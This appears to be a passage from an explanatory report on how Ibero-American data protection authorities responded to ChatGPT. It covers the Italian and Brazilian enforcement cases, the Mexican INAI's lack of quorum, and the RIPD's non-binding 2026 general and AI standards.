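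The Garante's findings on legal basis, transparency and age checks therefore have no legal force, although no court has rejected them on their merits. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported that, when the judgment came out, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. The Garante could still appeal at that time. No appeal has come to light, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment, but the Garante may have appealed.

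Cross-Border Data Forum also argues that the Italian restriction achieved a good deal without a lasting fine, because it led OpenAI to change ChatGPT in spring 2023. The fine took another year and a half and has so far not held up in court.

### Brazil's order to Meta

The Irish move took no power away from Colombia or Brazil, whose laws have no one-stop-shop with Europe. Other authorities outside the EU have finished their cases. Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial authorities closed a joint investigation in 2026, finding that OpenAI had collected personal information without adequate consent, according to apd.cat's *Canada closes investigation into OpenAI*.

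Brazil's ANPD has also shown that it can act quickly against a large American company. On 1 July 2024 it suspended a new privacy policy under which Meta would use posts from its platforms to train generative AI. The authority did not accept Meta's reliance on legitimate interest, and it found the information for users unclear and the protection of children inadequate. It also objected to the obstacles to opting out, especially for people without a Meta account. Jones Day reports that Brazilian users had to make eight clicks and fill in a long form, while Europeans needed three clicks and gave only brief information.

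Within weeks, Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil while it negotiated, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Suspends AI Tools in Brazil Amid Privacy Policy Dispute*. On 30 August the ANPD lifted the order and allowed the training to go ahead after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to object and exclude under-18s' data from training until a final settlement.

Meta's local presence explains part of this. The order named its Brazilian operation as well as the American parent, so the ANPD had someone in the country to notify and pursue. A technical note by the ANPD (2026) on Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, similarly names both X Corp. and its Brazilian subsidiary. In Colombia, by contrast, the SIC's announcement about ChatGPT named only an American company.

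But the threatened penalty was 50,000 reais a day. Ignoring the order for all 60 days would have cost Meta 3 million reais, or about $600,000, which is very little for a company of its size. Other pressures probably mattered more. Brazil is one of the four countries with the most Facebook users, and a fight with the regulator could have led to tougher measures. Meta had also just paused similar plans in Europe at the Irish authority's request, so it had already accepted that such training could wait.

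The ANPD's request was also easier to meet, because it wanted Meta to stop using posts under a new policy. OpenAI had already trained its models by the time the RIPD met, so an order to stop collecting data would have come too late to affect those models. An authority could still have demanded better notices or an easier way to object, as Italy did, and OpenAI had already built such tools for Europe. The comparison suggests that a local subsidiary helps an authority enforce an order, but a clear demand and a market the company wants to keep can matter more.

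### The INAI without a quorum

While it chaired the network, Mexico's INAI was left with too few board members to meet. Its board had seven seats and needed five members for a meeting. Two seats had been empty since the end of March 2022, and a third became vacant on 1 April 2023, leaving four members. The Senate, which was responsible for filling the seats, had put forward two names in March 2023, but the president objected to them.

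The board therefore could not lawfully meet when the network agreed on its ChatGPT action in April or announced it in May. By mid-June, more than 5,230 appeals were awaiting a decision, according to Artículo 19's *Amicus Curiae*, a brief that the freedom-of-expression group and other organisations submitted to Mexico's Supreme Court. The brief listed data protection cases among those affected.

The INAI's staff could still prepare cases and help organise an international meeting. A later INAI decision on an unrelated complaint about a public body's records shows that officials admitted the complaint and checked the evidence in early August 2023. Anything that required a board vote had to wait, so the INAI, which presided over the network, could not take a board decision for the first three and a half months of the ChatGPT action. On 23 August the Supreme Court allowed the four remaining members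 to sit and to use all of the institution's powers, and a week later the board lifted the suspension of deadlines that had begun on 10 April.

A constitutional reform abolished Mexico's INAI in December 2024, and in March 2025 its data protection work passed to the Secretariat for Anti-Corruption and Good Governance, a federal ministry that answers to the president. The ministry would now handle any Mexican case against OpenAI, although the RIPD's model rules call for an independent authority.

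## Common rules that followed the action

The RIPD kept writing common rules while the national inquiries showed little public activity. It sent an open letter to foreign companies, revised its general data protection standards in May 2026 and in November announced separate standards for artificial intelligence. None of these texts is binding, so no authority can fine a company for ignoring them.

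A non-binding rule gains legal force if a legislature copies it into a statute. By the RIPD's count, four countries gained data protection laws between 2016 and 2023. The network's 2017 standards may have contributed to these laws, but the count alone doesn't show that they did.

An authority can also use a non-binding rule to interpret a vague term in its own law. For example, Brazil's LGPD lets a company rely on legitimate interest, and the ANPD has to decide whether that interest outweighs people's rights. The ANPD could use the network's test to decide, although its decision would still rest on the LGPD. Colombia's SIC could not do the same, because Colombian law has no general legitimate-interest exception to interpret.

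Courts sometimes give weight to non-binding texts. The Court of Rome, for example, relied on a non-binding EDPB opinion when it annulled the Italian fine. But the GDPR gives the EDPB a formal role in interpreting the law, and the RIPD has no comparable one.

### From the 2019 recommendations to the 2023 working group

The network had guidance on AI well before ChatGPT. On 21 June 2019, in Naucalpan de Juárez, Mexico, its members approved general recommendations on processing personal data in AI and a companion document on applying data protection principles and rights in AI projects. The RIPD (2019) described the companion as more detailed and used its own 2017 standards as the common reference for both. The authorities that met about ChatGPT in April 2023 therefore already had a shared starting point, though the technology had changed a lot since 2019.

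In a declaration in Guatemala on 20 September 2023, the network approved working groups on several subjects, including ChatGPT. This is the clearest sign that it meant to continue its common work on the chatbot after the May announcement. No report, list of questions or recommendation from the ChatGPT group is publicly known. The members may have exchanged information in private, as the coordinated action allowed, or the group may have done very little.

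### The open letter to foreign companies

The network addressed its open letter to companies that process personal data on a large scale in its members' countries but have no establishment in any of them. Marval's *RIPD Open Letter to Foreign Data Controllers* dates the letter to the network's 22nd meeting of authorities but doesn't give the year. The 15th meeting took place in June 2017 and the 17th in June 2019, so at about one meeting a year the 22nd would fall around 2024.

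The RIPD invited these companies to appoint a representative in each country where they process personal data and to give the authority that person's contact details. The representative should have the power to act for the company before the authorities and the courts. The companies should also set up accessible channels for people's requests, security incidents and official notices. The network suggested something like an emergency button for urgent objections, particularly when someone spreads sexual or violent content without consent. That suggestion fits social networks better than a chatbot that mainly produces text.

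A representative in Colombia would have given the SIC someone to receive its questions and orders about ChatGPT. A fine would still have been hard to collect, because a representative does not have to hold any of the company's money.

The letter is subject to each country's legislation and creates no binding obligations for the network's members where it conflicts with local law. For example, an authority does not have to create a procedure for registering foreign representatives if its law has none. The letter only invites companies to appoint a representative, but the RIPD stressed that companies without one must still comply with national data protection law. Marval does not report that any company appointed a representative in response.

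### The general Standards of May 2026

On 26 May 2026, in Cartagena, Colombia, the network unanimously approved a new version of its 2017 standards. RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos de los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2026) is in effect a model data protection law in 45 articles. It covers all kinds of processing, with additions on AI throughout. It does not mention ChatGPT or OpenAI.

Article 12 allows processing based on legitimate interest, OpenAI's legal basis for training in Europe, if it passes the usual test of need and balance. The company must rule out reasonable alternatives that are equally effective and less intrusive, and consider what people could reasonably expect. Someone who described an illness on a forum in 2012 could hardly have expected a language model to learn from the post, and this would count against OpenAI.

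However, the article makes legitimate interest subject to each country's law, so Colombia's consent rule stands unless Colombia changes it. Article 18 adds that the use of AI does not by itself justify mass, indiscriminate or disproportionate collection of personal data. The network did not explain how much web scraping would be disproportionate, which is the main question for a company that trains its models on much of the public web.

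The right to object in Article 28 is the strongest provision for people whose information is in the training data. A company can normally refuse an objection if it proves that it has compelling reasons to continue, but the right is unconditional when the company relies on legitimate interest to develop or run an AI system.

But the article requires the company to take only "reasonable measures" to make the right effective, allowing for cases where it is not technically feasible to delete the data or stop using them completely. If Ana Torres, the fictional lawyer, objected, OpenAI could keep pages about her out of its next training run. The RIPD did not specify what OpenAI would have to do for her while the current model stayed in use, such as filtering ChatGPT's answers.

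Article 19 covers accuracy, which was not among the concerns reported in 2023. It applies the duty to keep data accurate and up to date to data used to train and test an AI system. Companies should also take steps to prevent or reduce false results and wrong inferences, and periodically check the system's reliability. These duties fit how a language model works better than a simple right to correct a record does, but the network set no acceptable error rate.

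The general Standards also cover the other concerns from 2023, with varying precision:

| Concern in 2023 | What the RIPD recommends | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Information for users | Tell people the purposes and legal basis, and the source of any data not collected from them | Whether "public websites" is a precise enough source |
| Transfers to third parties | Disclose recipients and purposes; send data abroad only under listed safeguards or exceptions, one of which is express consent | When sharing data within a country requires consent |
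| Age checks | Effective age verification "when relevant", depending on the risk | Which services need it, and which methods are good enough |
| Security | Protection suited to the risk, including monitoring of AI systems; notice to the authority of breaches that pose a risk | How many hours or days "without delay" allows |

Article 5, one of the most useful provisions for a future ChatGPT case, recommends that national laws cover foreign companies whose processing relates to offering goods or services to residents. If Colombia adopted this rule, the SIC would no longer have to argue that OpenAI collects data in Colombia. The SIC would also have a better argument that the law protects people who have never used ChatGPT, since OpenAI trains its models partly to offer the service to Colombians.

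Under Article 41, a company planning high-risk processing should first assess its effects on people. If serious risks would remain without further safeguards, the company should consult the authority before it starts. A national law with this rule could have led OpenAI to consult an authority before launching ChatGPT. Article 42 recommends that authorities have the power to order urgent provisional measures, as Italy's did with OpenAI and Brazil's did with Meta.

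The same article calls for fully autonomous authorities but accepts "functionally effective" autonomy where a country cannot provide more. A government that put a ministry in charge, as Mexico did, could cite this exception to defend its decision.

The new text barely changes how the authorities work together. Article 45 lets states arrange to pass on complaints, help with each other's investigations and share information. It creates no lead authority and no procedure for settling disagreements, so a second action on ChatGPT would depend as much as the first did on the authorities' willingness to cooperate.

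### The AI Standards of November 2026

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced the network's standards on personal data in AI systems on 12 November 2026. *La Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos aprueba unos Estándares internacionales pioneros* (AEPD, 2026) describes them as the first international instrument to cover the subject comprehensively in a set of articles. This is not an independent assessment, because the AEPD helped organise the work as the network's secretariat.

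The most important rule for OpenAI comes from the AI Standards, under which the fact that data are publicly available does not by itself authorise a company to train AI on them. This directly addresses the 2023 concern about legal basis, because OpenAI took almost all its pre-training data from public sources. The rule still leaves room for another justification, such as legitimate interest in a country that accepts it.

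The network's standard is not binding, so the Argentine authority could not apply it in place of the country's statute. The authority could read the statute's consent exception for public sources narrowly in AI cases, but a lasting change would have to come from the legislature.

The AEPD also announced rules on inferred data, meaning what an AI system deduces about a person without being told. If someone keeps asking a chatbot about insulin doses, the system may infer that they have diabetes, but they may be asking for a parent. The RIPD did not list inferences as a separate concern in 2023, but inferences relate to accuracy and to people's rights over their data. Under the general Standards, inferences need safeguards for quality and proportionality, and people can demand a portable copy of the data they provided but not of the inferences.

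People should also be able to find out whether an AI system has used their data. This addresses two of the concerns from 2023, information and data subject rights, and matters most for people who have never had a ChatGPT account. To answer such a request, OpenAI might have to search a vast collection of web pages, and a common name would not be enough to identify the person.

People should be able to challenge automated decisions and demand real human intervention. The general Standards contain a fuller version of this right, which covers decisions that are "exclusively or essentially" automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The reviewer must be able to understand the main reasons for the system's result, assess that result critically and depart from it. El Derecho's *La Red Iberoamericana actualiza el marco común de privacidad* (2026) explains "essentially" as a response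 to systems in which a human takes part only for show.

None of the concerns reported in 2023 was about automated decisions, and an ordinary chat with ChatGPT rarely involves one. The rule would matter if, for example, an employer used the chatbot to reject job applicants. The employer would then normally be the controller for that decision and would have to provide the human review.

The AI Standards include specific guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images, and on agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps. ChatGPT, as the network knew it in 2023, was generative AI. Agents raise further questions about third parties. For example, an agent arranging a meeting may read a user's emails and calendar, which contain information about colleagues who never agreed to let the agent use it.

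### The Summit in Madrid

After the vote in Cartagena, the network planned to send the general Standards to the Ibero-American General Secretariat (SEGIB), which supports cooperation between the region's governments. According to El Derecho, the aim was for the heads of state and government to consider adopting the Standards at the Ibero-American Summit in Madrid on 4–5 November 2026.

Ministers responsible for digital policy considered the Standards first, at a meeting listed for 3 November on the Summit's website, XXX Cumbre Iberoamericana (2026). Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) reports that they "validated" the Standards as non-binding frameworks that respect each country's laws and priorities. This gave the general Standards political support beyond the data protection authorities, but it did not mean that the Summit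 had adopted them.

It is unclear whether the Summit itself adopted them. Ruiz Devesa (2026) reports in *La cumbre del relanzamiento iberoamericano* that the leaders agreed on a final declaration, although four countries dissociated themselves from particular paragraphs. Adoption would make it easier to press national legislatures to use the general Standards as a model, but it would not turn them into law. Ruiz Devesa cautions that many of the measures approved in Madrid still have to be carried out.

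### Whether the ChatGPT action led to the rules

Much of the work behind the 2026 rules began before the ChatGPT action, although the same network was responsible for both and they address many of the same problems. The network's 2021–2025 plan, which predates ChatGPT, called for common criteria on technologies such as AI. The preamble to the general Standards cites the 2019 AI recommendations and does not mention the 2023 action.

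The revision was also part of a wider programme. *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos*, Remolina Angarita's study for SEGIB, presented the update as part of carrying out the Ibero-American charter of digital rights. Its chapter on why the rules needed modernising covers proposals from the United Nations and the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, as well as a proposed Inter-American convention on personal data. SEGIB (2026) listed the data protection standards among the charter's outputs, alongside standards on consumer protection and digital identity that have no obvious connection with ChatGPT.

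The standards' age was another reason to update them. RIPD's *Estándares de Protección de Datos Personales para los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2017), which grew out of a request by the 2016 Summit, was almost nine years old by the time of the Cartagena vote. The update also had to cover subjects far from chatbots, such as neurodata (information about a person's brain activity). The RIPD (2023) had already issued a separate declaration on neurodata.

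National laws were also changing. Derechos Digitales' *Protección de datos* (2026) describes how Paraguay had a new data protection framework, Chile was preparing to apply a long-delayed reform, and Argentina was debating what to do with a law more than two decades old. An up-to-date model was useful to countries at this stage, regardless of the outcome of the ChatGPT cases.

The best evidence that the action had some influence is the September 2023 working group, which the network set up to deal with ChatGPT by name. Its members could have passed on what they learned to the people drafting the AI Standards. The Standards' rule on public data addresses a problem that ChatGPT had made hard to ignore, but the ANPD had faced the same problem in its Meta case, and European authorities had been discussing it since 2023. The action may well have influenced what the AI Standards cover, but the network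 would probably have written rules on AI without it. Stronger evidence would have to come from the working group's papers or the drafting records.
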